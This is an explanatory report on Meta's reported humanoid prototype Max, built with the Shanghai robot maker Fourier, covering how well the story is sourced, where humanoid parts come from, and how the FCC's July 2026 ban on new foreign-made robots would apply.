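# US–China tensions over Meta's humanoid robot partnership with Fourier

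## What Meta and Fourier are reported to have built

Meta, the US owner of Facebook and Instagram, built a prototype humanoid robot in 2026 with Fourier, a robotics company in Shanghai, according to a news report of 31 October 2026. The prototype is known internally as Max, and the two companies were already working on a second, Max 2, by the time of the report. Meta hopes that such robots will one day do chores in people's homes.

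Three months earlier, on 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had barred new foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds. The FCC is the US agency that must authorize most electronic devices before they go on sale. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS, describes the ban as aimed at China. A home robot carries sensors around private rooms, so it matters who builds it and who can change its software.

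Almost everything publicly known about Max comes from one article in The Information, a US subscription news site that covers the technology industry. *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push* relied on unnamed "people familiar with the initiative". Outlets in at least six languages have since retold the story, and their versions differ in places.

### The robot and how the companies made it

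Max is about 1.5 metres (just under five feet) tall and weighs about 48 kg. It runs on Jetson Thor, an Nvidia chip for running AI models on board a robot. Its face is a screen that can imitate human expressions, and its five-fingered hands can pick up small objects. These details appear in BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発 Museの「身体」として* (2026), a Japanese finance site's summary of the report. TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026) adds that the robot's speakers are in its chest.

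Citing the same report, Hintze writes in *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine* that the hardware apparently comes from Fourier. It is unclear how much of the hardware was new. The reported build time of three months is short for a humanoid, and would be less surprising if the engineers had started from one of Fourier's existing models. Neither company has said whether they did.

According to *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*, from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, Max has a separate software platform for motion control. This presumably means that the code that balances the robot and moves its joints is separate from the AI that decides what the robot should do. It does not establish which company wrote that code.

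InternetUA's *Meta створила гуманоїда для ШІ Muse* (2026) also reports that Max has cameras and sensors that recognize gestures from up to three metres away and voices from up to five. These ranges deserve some caution because InternetUA took its story from another Ukrainian outlet, which cited The Information, and the fuller summary by BigGo ファイナンス omits them.

Meta's robotics team travelled to China for the build. Li-Chen Miller, the vice president in charge of Meta's robotics products, was at Fourier's Shanghai factory for nearly two months, according to Liu and Tao (2026). Their article, *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity*, appeared in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times and also draws on the original report. Such a long stay by an executive of that rank suggests joint engineering more than an off-the-shelf purchase,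 though what Miller did there is not public.

Meta showed Max to a group of employees at an internal robotics summit in late August, and the two companies began work on Max 2 in September. They plan to give it a redesigned torso, better hands for manipulating objects, a projector and extra sensors to help it on stairs. BigGo ファイナンス lists its height, weight and computer as undisclosed.

### How well supported the account is

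Meta has confirmed only a small part of this. It told The Information that its work with Fourier is for internal research and experimentation, and that it has no sales plan or release date. PCWPlus' *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026), from a Hungarian technology site, treats the statement as confirmation of the collaboration, which seems right, since Meta was explaining the purpose of the joint work. But the statement has reached the public second-hand, and as the other outlets relay it, it does not confirm Max's specifications, the three-month build, Miller's stay in Shanghai or the work on Max 2. Those details still rest on the unnamed sources.

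钛媒体 reports, citing the same sources, that the project's final aim is a mature consumer product, with no timetable. This goes further than Meta does but need not contradict it. In PCWPlus's wording, Meta does not plan to sell "these machines", and it could still hope to sell a later robot developed from them. TechNode reports that the current units are for research meant to support a future consumer robot. Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, also describes a household launch as far off. Meta's statement is best read as covering only Max and perhaps Max 2.

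Fourier has not formally confirmed the collaboration, as Liu and Tao note, and does not seem to have denied it. On 2 November it told the Global Times that it would share any further updates through official channels. Reuters, whose short item is reproduced in AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026), could not immediately verify the report. The number of outlets that carried the story therefore adds very little to its reliability.

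The evidence from outside the original article is thin. Liu and Tao cite public job postings in which Meta sought a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai in September and a product design engineer for its Robotics Studio in Shenzhen in October. The Shenzhen job covers work from early design to mass production. These postings fit a company that is building robots with Chinese suppliers, and the mention of mass production is slightly at odds with the phrase "internal research". But job advertisements often describe a whole development cycle, and Liu and Tao report nothing that ties either posting to Fourier or Max.

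The retellings also disagree about which senior executive reportedly told colleagues at Meta that humanoids were the "physical embodiment" of Muse, the company's AI agent for consumers. BigGo ファイナンス names Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, while 钛媒体 and Hintze name Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Bosworth is more likely, because The Information lists him among the topics of its article and does not list Zuckerberg.

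Neither company appears to have made a further statement since early November. *Meta’s Max brings the ‘Rosie the Robot’ dream closer* (Sandle, 11 November 2026) is about the technical problem of getting a machine to understand a home well enough to move around in it.

### Fourier

Fourier began in Shanghai in 2015 by making rehabilitation robots, which help patients recover movement, and gradually moved into humanoids. Liu and Tao trace its main line from the GR-1 through the GR-2 to the GR-3, which the company unveiled in August 2025 for companionship and assisted care. It had released the N1, its first open-source humanoid, that April. Another model, the GR Nano, was on show at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, probably while the reported work on Max was under way.

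Fourier had already built several generations of humanoids when it joined the project, and it had experience with machines that work close to frail people. Max has an expressive face and is intended for the home, so it resembles the GR-3 in purpose, but that is not evidence that one derives from the other.

### Meta's robotics effort

Meta's own work on humanoids became public in February 2025. Silicon UK's *Meta Looks To Develop AI-Powered Humanoid Robots* describes a memo in which Bosworth told staff the company would create a robotics product group within Reality Labs, its headset and smart glasses division, to research and develop consumer humanoids. Marc Whitten, a former chief executive of the self-driving car company Cruise, was to run it. According to GZERO Media, the robots were to use Llama, Meta's family of language models at the time, and start with household chores.

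Meta planned to sell its own robot and also to supply the AI, sensors and software for robots that other companies would make and sell, much as Google supplies Android to phone makers. iphonewalle's *Like Apple, Meta is Working on Humanoid Robots* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Meta intended to build some hardware itself and to work with robot manufacturers on prototypes. Bloomberg also reported at the time that Meta had discussed its plans with Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, and Figure AI, an American one. A joint prototype with an outside manufacturer therefore matches what Meta had said it would do. Meta's reasons for choosing Fourier are not public, though cost and manufacturing speed are the usual explanations for choosing a Chinese partner.

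Later in 2025 Bosworth called humanoids Meta's next "AR size bet", comparing them to its spending on augmented reality. Heath, in *Humanoid robots are Meta’s next ‘AR-size bet’*, took this to mean billions of dollars. Bosworth saw software as the bottleneck, especially for controlling dexterous hands. According to Particle.news' summary, *Meta Confirms Humanoid Robotics Bet, Reveals ‘Metabot’ and Software‑First Platform*, Meta was developing a "world model", an AI system that predicts what will happen when the robot acts, and an internal humanoid called Metabot as a reference design. If that summary is right, Max is not Meta's first attempt at a humanoid. How the two machines are related is unknown.

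Miller, the executive who later went to Shanghai, joined the robotics team that autumn. Chang and Hsiao report in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that Miller had previously led wearable projects, including the Orion augmented reality prototype and the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses.

In spring 2026, Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a San Diego startup that builds foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) for humanoids. Mossalgue reported on 4 May 2026, in *Meta buys a humanoid brain*, that Meta placed the two founders in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI research group. According to Pulse 2.0's *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta*, the founders believed that robots should learn directly from human experience and not only through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, often to produce training data.

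The purchase strengthened the part of the work that Meta had always meant to keep for itself. If the reports are accurate, Meta is working on the robot's intelligence while Fourier contributes most of the body. BigGo ファイナンス interprets the partnership similarly.

### The timeline and the US ban

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Meta sets up a robotics group for consumer humanoids | Internal memo, widely reported |
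| Autumn 2025 | Miller moves from smart glasses to robotics | Internal announcement and Miller's LinkedIn profile |
| Spring 2026 | Meta buys Assured Robot Intelligence | Reported on 4 May |
| Late May or early June 2026 | Work on Max begins | Inferred from the length of the build |
| 28 July 2026 | The FCC bars new foreign-made humanoids | Official action |
| Late August 2026 | Meta shows Max to staff | Unnamed sources |
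| September 2026 | Work on Max 2 begins | Unnamed sources |
| 31 October 2026 | The project becomes public | News report |
| 2 November 2026 | Fourier declines to confirm it | Reply to the Global Times |

The ban on 28 July appears to have come during the first build, which took three months. This is an inference, because the retellings don't give a start date. If the engineers finished shortly before the showing in late August, they started in late May or early June and were about two months in when the ban came. But if Max was ready a month or more before the showing, the ban came just after the build. The ban is very unlikely to have come before the work started, because three months from 28 July runs to late October, after the showing.

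It is more certain that the ban came before Max 2, because any date in September is later than 28 July. If the unnamed sources are right about the month, Meta and Fourier chose to start a second robot with the ban already in place. That choice fits Meta's description of the project as research, since the ban concerns access to the US market and Meta says it is not selling anything. It would also make sense if Meta was betting that the rules would change, or production would move, by the time there was a product. The dates don't show which reason Meta had. The Information lists the FCC among its article's topics, so its reporters evidently saw a connection too.

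### What the companies have not disclosed

Several facts that would determine how sensitive the partnership is are missing from the public record:

- The terms of the contract. It is not known what Meta pays, how long the arrangement lasts or whether Fourier may do similar work for others.
- Who owns the designs. If Meta owns them, it could in principle take a later version to a factory outside China. If Fourier does, Meta would need its consent or a new robot.
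- Whether Meta holds any equity in Fourier. Neither company has announced a stake.
- Who writes the firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware and that its maker can often update remotely. The separate motion-control platform could be Fourier's, Meta's or a joint product. Whoever maintains it may keep a way into the robot after delivery.
- Where the prototypes are, and how many exist. BigGo ファイナンス gives no location for the August summit. If it took place in the United States, at least one robot has probably crossed the Pacific; if it took place in China, they may all still be there.

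## Why US companies turn to Chinese robot makers

Meta has not said why it chose a Shanghai company, but the choice is unsurprising because Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoid robots and American developers buy many of their parts from China. The US government wants to reduce that dependence. When the FCC announced its ban, its chair, Brendan Carr, said the aim was to "secure America's critical supply chains" (Chan, 2026, *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025*, Associated Press).

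### The parts of a humanoid and where they come from

Actuators, the units that move a humanoid's joints, account for most of its cost. An actuator usually combines a motor with either a reducer (a gearbox that reduces speed to increase force) or a screw that turns rotation into a straight push. It also has bearings, an encoder to measure the joint's position and a circuit board to drive the motor.

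McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for one humanoid robot cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators account for 40–60% of that, sensors for 10–20%, the computer for 10–15%, and the frame and the battery for 5–10% each. This breakdown doesn't show how expensive hands can be, because it divides their cost between actuators and sensors. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to leverage EV experience and Chinese partners to ace humanoids market* estimates that the new hands of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus V3, account for nearly 20% of its parts cost.

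The table below adds capacity shares from McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* and SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, a March 2025 survey of suppliers.

| Part | Main producers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Yaskawa and Panasonic (Japan), Siemens and Bosch (Germany), Rockwell (US, about 7%) | SemiAnalysis |
| Magnets inside the motors | China 90%, Japan 3%, US 3% | McKinsey |
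| Reducers | Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | McKinsey |
| Roller screws | SKF (Sweden) and a few Asian specialists | McKinsey |
| Precision bearings | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | McKinsey |
| Encoders | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | McKinsey |
| Force sensors | ATI Industrial Automation (US), OnRobot (Denmark) | McKinsey |
| Hands | Simple grippers mostly from Germany, some from the US; no settled market yet for five-fingered hands | SemiAnalysis |
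| Battery cells | Chinese companies about 80% | SemiAnalysis |
| Computer | Nvidia (US); Tesla uses its own | McKinsey |

China has a very strong hold on the supply of magnets and batteries, but a much weaker one on reducers and force sensors. In principle, an American company could buy most of the other parts from Japan, Germany or South Korea. Magnets are harder to buy elsewhere, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that magnet shortages affected Optimus production. The United States is a major supplier of very few of the listed parts besides the computer. Max, for example, has an Nvidia chip in a body that apparently came from Fourier.

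Much of China's advantage comes from its electric car industry. Electric cars and humanoids use similar motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics, so Chinese suppliers already had factories and customers when companies began building humanoids. Suppliers elsewhere have less reason to invest, because humanoid orders are still too small to justify a dedicated production line.

### Who ships the robots

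News reports on the ban put China's market share at about 85% and global shipments in 2025 at about 15,000. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) attributes the 85% to the bank Barclays, which estimated deployments (robots put to use), not shipments. The 15,000 appears alongside company figures from Omdia, a research firm. Omdia's total in January was about 13,000, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026), so the firm may have revised its count.

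CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, relayed another estimate from the research firm IDC, and Sun (2026) reported a range from Morgan Stanley. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the German consultancy Roland Berger, counts production. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) give competing counts for the first half of 2026. GDN Online traces TechNode's count to Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm.

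| Period | Counted by | World total | Chinese share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | 13,000, later about 15,000 | Most | Ngo; Chan |
| 2025 | IDC | About 18,000 | Most | CGTN |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 13,000–16,000 | Up to 90% | Sun |
| 2025 | Roland Berger (production) | About 16,000 | About 94%, from its regional figures | Roland Berger |
| 2025 | Barclays (deployments) | Not given | About 85% | ABC News |
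| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Over 97% | TechNode |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | At least 86% (the top five makers, all Chinese) | Counterpoint Research |

The estimates probably differ partly because research firms define "humanoid" differently. IDC credits AgiBot, the Shanghai company that led its ranking, with about 5,200 robots in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size. A stricter definition would shrink the totals a lot. The rise from 85% to 97% is also not a reliable trend, since different firms produced the two figures by different methods. The Chinese lead is similarly large in all the counts. According to Omdia, AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

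Chinese companies lead in making robots, but they don't yet lead in useful household robots. Counterpoint found that entertainment, performance, research and data collection made up over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses above 70%. Both findings can be right only if "commercial" includes uses such as renting out dancing robots. Nobody has shown that a Chinese maker can supply the household robot Meta ultimately wants.

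### What Chinese parts save

Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for one humanoid in 2025 cost about $46,000 with the Chinese supply chain and nearly $130,000 without it, according to *Humanoid Buy #2*, an investment newsletter (Trader Joe, 2026). The comparison assumes a complete switch from one supply chain to the other and excludes software, research and profit. The newsletter's quotation does not include the robot design or production volume behind the estimate, and either could change the result considerably.

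The $130,000 figure looks high next to other evidence. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) reports that Chinese components can be 20–40% cheaper than Western ones. At that discount, $46,000 of Chinese parts would cost roughly $58,000 to $77,000 elsewhere. Reaching $130,000 would require much wider price gaps, which exist for some precision parts. A Leaderdrive reducer sometimes costs a third as much as one from Harmonic Drive, though Harmonic Drive's are still more reliable. Roland Berger says that US supply chain rules and export controls make critical components two to three times as expensive. A threefold difference is therefore plausible for some precision parts, but perhaps too high for a whole robot.

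Finished robots are harder to compare. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at 99,000 yuan, about $14,000, according to KrASIA's *From sci-fi to factory floors*. Knuhtsen and colleagues give a current price of $27,300 before tax, down from more than $50,000 over the previous 12 to 18 months, and say some buyers have paid well under $20,000. The launch price was presumably for a basic version. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the parts in a G1 cost only $8,976.

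Tesla does not sell Optimus yet. China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026) reports that Musk has put off public sales until the end of 2027, and cites Counterpoint's estimate that each V3 costs more than $60,000 to make in the second half of 2026. In Schneider's *The Robots Are Here*, a June 2026 interview, Niko Ciminelli, a venture investor and one of the analysts behind the Unitree study, compared the $100,000 humanoids that American developers talk about with a Unitree robot that has 80% of the capability for around $30,000.

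That 80% is a guess, and some of the price gap exists because the cheap robots are less capable. The G1 can carry 5 kg with its arms bent for 10 to 15 minutes before its motors need to cool. Most of the cheap robots that businesses use still have a person controlling them remotely.

Speed may have mattered to Meta as much as price. Unitree can turn a new actuator design into a sample within weeks because it makes its own motors and gearboxes and has other suppliers close by. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a Western company may need more than three months for a custom motor and gearbox, since the work passes between several firms. Meta and Fourier reportedly built all of Max in about that time, though starting from one of Fourier's existing robots could also explain the pace.

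Meta was also already familiar with Chinese robots. Knuhtsen and colleagues list Meta, Nvidia and Apple among the companies that have bought Unitree G1 humanoids by the hundred for research.

### The case that the two industries complement each other

Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, argues from the Meta project that American AI companies and Chinese hardware companies are natural partners, and that decoupling them is "simply unrealistic". In remarks quoted by Liu and Tao, Chen says that Meta is strong in AI and relatively weak in making hardware, while Fourier has experience of engineering for mass production and much lower costs than its American competitors. Chen adds that China makes a high proportion of its own motors, reducers and sensors, and that its factories give robot makers plenty of real operating data.

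The Global Times is state-run, and this conclusion suits Beijing, which wants the US market to stay open to Chinese robots. Liu and Tao quote nobody who disagrees. Still, the American and European evidence on cost and speed supports much of what Chen says about the two industries.

The claim about Fourier itself is less well supported. Fourier is not among the five largest makers in either count for early 2026. Counterpoint counted 650 robots shipped in six months by the fifth-largest, Leju Robotics, so by that count Fourier shipped no more than 650. This is plenty of experience for building a prototype, but some way short of proven mass production.

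Chen's point about data is also a reason to doubt the conclusion. If Chinese factories generate data that improves Chinese robots' AI, the American advantage in the partnership will shrink. Chinese makers are working toward this. Unitree plans to spend almost $300 million on AI research and development, and AgiBot is developing its own foundation model. The two industries could go from complementing each other in 2026 to competing directly a few years later.

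In a second case, Nvidia and Unitree presented the H2 Plus in June 2026. It is a reference design that other developers can build on. Unitree supplies the body and Nvidia the software platform, Isaac GR00T. Liu and Tao describe the H2 Plus as a way to give researchers advanced hardware and open software without tying them to a proprietary system.

The division of labour is close to the one reported for Max, but Nvidia and Meta have different commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to many robot makers and gains whichever of them succeeds, so a cheap, popular Chinese robot body helps it. Meta hopes to have its own consumer robot, and a strong Chinese manufacturer could become a competitor. The Nvidia project is also more exposed politically, because the Pentagon recently put Unitree on its list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military or aid it, which Beijing denies.

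### The dependence argument and the drone precedent

Critics accept most of the facts Chen relies on but worry about their consequences. In Schneider's interview, Ciminelli asks why China would keep supplying American robot makers while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Ciminelli argues that American companies could not build robots at all if Beijing stopped. Changes to China's export licensing have already unsettled the magnet market. Ciminelli also does not expect better American software to make up for the hardware gap, because Chinese researchers are good at AI too and few buyers will pay several times as much for a somewhat smarter robot.

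These critics see a precedent in DJI, the Chinese drone company. In January 2013 DJI released the Phantom 1 for $679. It had no built-in camera and flew for ten minutes, but it cost about half as much as the parts for a home-built drone. DJI's revenue went from $4 million in 2011 to $130 million in 2013. The company made its own flight controller, the most difficult component, and used each generation of drones to pay for a better one. The head of 3DR, an American competitor, estimated that DJI cut prices by as much as 70% in under a year. By 2016–17 DJI held about 70% of the consumer market, and 3DR, GoPro and France's Parrot had left it or were leaving.

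Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Unitree as following much the same path. It sells an imperfect robot to researchers and hobbyists, makes the most expensive component in-house and spends the proceeds on the next model. It also has room to cut prices in a price war. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) puts Unitree's average price at about $25,000 and its gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at roughly 60%.

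The drone precedent fits Fourier less well. DJI drove out its competitors by selling cheap finished drones, and Meta is not helping Fourier sell anything in the United States. Whatever Meta pays for a few prototypes is unlikely to change the balance of the industry. The more realistic worry is that Fourier may learn what a large American company wants from a home robot. The contract is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether Fourier could reuse that knowledge. Meta's purchases of Unitree's G1 robots are closer to the drone precedent because they directly help fund Unitree's next generation of robots.

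The FCC's decision in December 2025 to add foreign drones to its list of banned equipment also shows the risk of cutting off supply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026) that the government's abrupt switch "left industry in the lurch", and that it should have built up domestic production while gradually reducing reliance on China. Humanoid makers may be in a better position than drone makers were, because Japan and South Korea produce many of the crucial robot parts, while the drone supply chain is entirely Chinese.

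### Building an American supply chain

IEEE Spectrum explains that American robot makers gain if the government shuts out Chinese competitors, as long as they can keep their Chinese suppliers.

Tesla says it is localizing its supply chains and reducing their risks by making more parts itself where it can, according to Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus*. It designs its own motors and gearboxes for Optimus and has adapted the computer from its cars. But Sun reported in 2025, in *Tesla can’t make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say*, that Tesla and Figure relied heavily on Chinese suppliers for actuators, joints and ball screws. Without them, Tesla might not reach its target production cost of $20,000. Tesla's main suppliers have since been adding capacity in China and abroad, according to Counterpoint Research.

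Smaller companies are often more dependent still. Sunday Robotics, Dyna and XDOF, all American startups, run their hardware teams out of China.

Shen (2026), in *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem*, sees in-house development as the typical American approach. McKinsey considers it a necessity because no one yet sells a standard humanoid actuator. Companies that make their own actuators still depend on suppliers further up the chain. Ciminelli says that many American firms wind their own motors but buy everything that goes into them, including the magnets. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that establishing high-volume magnet production outside China would take five to ten years.

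The ban adds pressure to do this faster, partly because a robot assembled in the United States can still count as foreign if foreign parts make up too much of its component cost. Analysts expect the ban to help American companies more than it hurts Chinese ones. Kangyuxiao Li of the research firm Morningstar told the Associated Press that it takes an important future market away from Chinese makers and shields American developers from price competition. Li did not expect it to slow China's progress much, given its manufacturing base and other export markets. Lian Jye Su of Omdia thought the ban could disrupt collaborations between American and Chinese companies, citing the Nvidia design as an example. Roland Berger expects trade rules in general to push the industry into separate regional supply chains that work poorly together.

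Forecasts for humanoid robots in 2030 differ so much that at least one must be badly wrong. JPMorgan expects US production to reach 300,000 to 400,000 by then (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 446,000 a year by 2030, while Smart Analytics Global expects only about 500,000 worldwide. JPMorgan's forecast implies at least 600-fold growth from the roughly 500 robots that Roland Berger attributes to North America in 2025. American factories could assemble that many robots by 2030 only if they had enough actuators, and most of the capacity to make those parts is now in Asia.

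## The US ban on new foreign-made robots

The FCC, not Congress, imposed the ban by making new foreign-made robot models ineligible for the equipment authorization that most electronic devices need because they emit radio energy.

### How a security finding closes the market

The legal chain has five steps:

1. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the FCC to publish the Covered List. This is a list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.
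2. National security authorities decide what goes on the list. On 27 July 2026 an interagency body convened by the White House sent the FCC a National Security Determination on robots. It sent another on power inverters, which connect equipment such as solar panels and batteries to the grid.
3. On 28 July the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list in a notice numbered DA 26-786. The change took effect at once.
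4. FCC rules prohibit equipment on the list from receiving an authorization. Anyone applying for one must certify that their product is not covered.
5. Without an authorization, a company generally cannot import, market or sell the robot. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a law firm's briefing, gives the penalties as fines, cease-and-desist orders and seizure, with possible criminal prosecution for wilful violations.

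The FCC (2026) concluded in the notice that the Act required it to list the robots once it received the determination. In a fact sheet published the same day, the FCC (2026) added that it "cannot update this list on its own". It therefore held no public consultation, and did not name the agencies involved in the decision. In *Tip of the Spear*, Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind", and say this is why security officials like it.

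### The stated risks and the evidence for them

The interagency body found two unacceptable risks: "a supply chain vulnerability that could disrupt U.S. economic and national security" and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and people's safety. In the passage the FCC quotes, which does not mention China, the body warns that hostile actors could use data from robots to "surveil Americans" or help foreign intelligence services, and could take control of the robots remotely.

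The notice itself has no incidents or figures about robots. The evidence is in the attached determination. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes three cases from it:

- In early 2026 a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. They could reach live camera feeds, microphone audio and detailed maps of homes.
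- In September 2025 an exploit, which press reports linked to Unitree robots, let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby. This raised the possibility of a "humanoid botnet" that spreads by itself.
- In April 2025 a report identified what may have been a pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made four-legged robots. It gave remote access to the camera and full control of the machine.

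K&L Gates says in one place that the 7,000 robots are in American homes and in another that they are in homes worldwide, so the number in American homes could be much smaller.

These are serious failures, and the household case closely resembles what could go wrong with a home humanoid. But they are better evidence for a security standard than for a ban based on where a robot was made, because a careless American manufacturer could ship the same kind of vulnerability. Only the backdoor suggests that a manufacturer may have acted deliberately. K&L Gates does not describe any case of a foreign government spying through a robot or link any of the incidents to Fourier.

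The case for the supply chain risk relies more on argument. According to K&L Gates, the interagency body considers advanced robotics critical to defence, homeland security and rebuilding American industry. If that is right, relying on foreign makers is dangerous even when their robots are secure. China's hold on the supply of magnets and batteries partly supports this argument.

### The definition applied to Max

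According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), an advanced robotic device is any "mechanical mobile device", explicitly including humanoids, that meets all of the criteria below.

| Criterion | What is known of Max | Does Max meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground | It is a humanoid, and the stair sensors planned for Max 2 suggest that it walks | Almost certainly |
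| Operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, on commands or in response to sensor data | Meta wants such robots to do chores; Max reportedly responds to voices and gestures | Almost certainly |
| Weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station | It reportedly weighs about 48 kg | Yes, by a factor of 24 |
| Has a sensor that can perceive its environment | It reportedly has cameras | Yes |
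| Has a component capable of a network connection of at least 200 kbps in either direction | No details are public | Very probably |
| Has software, on board or remote, that controls its navigation, movement perception, data collection or remote operation | It reportedly has a motion-control platform and an Nvidia chip for AI models | Yes |

The network link is the only criterion that the reports about Max don't cover. But the 200 kbps threshold is very low. Ordinary Wi-Fi is hundreds of times faster, and a wired connection counts too. Meta could in theory avoid the definition by building a robot with no network link, but that robot couldn't receive remote updates or use AI that runs on Meta's servers, which makes little sense for a machine that is supposed to embody Muse.

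The FCC interprets operation "at a distance" broadly. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in August that guided warehouse vehicles may count, even if they only follow predefined paths. A humanoid that finds its own way around a house fits the description much more clearly.

Max's specifications come from unnamed sources, but almost any useful home humanoid would meet all six criteria. The ban would apply if Max also counts as "foreign-produced", which depends on where it is made and how much of its component cost is American.

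### What the definition excludes

The definition leaves out several kinds of machine:

- connected road vehicles of any weight
- vehicles that run only on rails
- drones, which have their own entry on the list
- unmanned underwater vehicles
- fixed robots for industrial or medical use, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor
- medical devices

The medical exclusion could matter to Fourier, which began with rehabilitation robots. It covers anything classified as a device under section 513 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, including surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered mobility aids. A product can qualify even if it is exempt from review before sale. A Fourier machine that helps patients relearn to walk would probably qualify.

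Max would not qualify as a medical device, because household chores are not a medical purpose. The GR-3's status is less clear, because Fourier presents it as a robot for companionship and assisted care. Looking after people does not by itself make a robot a medical device, so Fourier would need to show that US law classifies the GR-3 as one.

### What the ban leaves alone

The ban applies only to new models. Companies can still make, import and sell any model that the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026, and people can keep using robots they already own. An older robot with poor security can therefore stay on the market while a new and much safer one cannot enter it.

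The FCC also says the ban does not affect sales to federal agencies or their use of the robots. This is odd for a national security measure. The reason is probably that a different agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, manages the federal government's own use of radio.

Max is almost certainly not protected as an existing model. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a product that had no authorization by 28 July is not protected, even if it was already developed or in stock before then. Max was probably still being built then, and no outlet has reported an authorization for it.

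Companies can still import small batches of unauthorized prototypes, but only for development or testing, and they may not market or sell them (Skadden, 2026). Meta describes Max as internal research, which fits this exception well. The current limit is 4,000 units, but Wiley reports that the FCC has proposed cutting it to 40 for equipment on the Covered List. Forty robots would be plenty for laboratory work but too few for a large trial in people's homes.

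The protection for older models may not be permanent. The law firm Pillsbury points to a recent FCC proposal to stop further imports of already approved foreign drones that the agency considers "military-grade". The FCC has not proposed this for robots.

### Why changing an approved robot can trigger the ban

Normally, a company can modify an authorized device without applying for a new authorization. The FCC calls such modifications "permissive changes." A Class I change does not degrade the technical characteristics the manufacturer originally reported, and generally needs no filing. For a Class II change, the manufacturer must submit test results and wait for the FCC's acknowledgement before marketing the modified device.

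In October 2025 the FCC withdrew manufacturers' freedom to change authorized equipment on the Covered List, and the new rule took effect on 26 December (FCC, 2025). When robots were added to the list in July 2026, the rule applied to models that were already authorized. Their makers could keep selling them but could no longer change them, even with a security patch. The ban would therefore have stopped companies from fixing known security holes, although the government had justified it partly on cybersecurity grounds.

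The FCC dealt with this on the same day. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lets manufacturers issue software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include security patches and updates that keep a robot working with new operating systems. After listing drones, the FCC took a month to grant a similar waiver.

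It is less clear whether the waiver covers updates that teach a robot new tasks. The FCC allows all updates that ensure "continued functionality", which may not include one that teaches a robot to load a dishwasher. This could become a problem for makers of household robots, who expect to improve them through software long after the sale.

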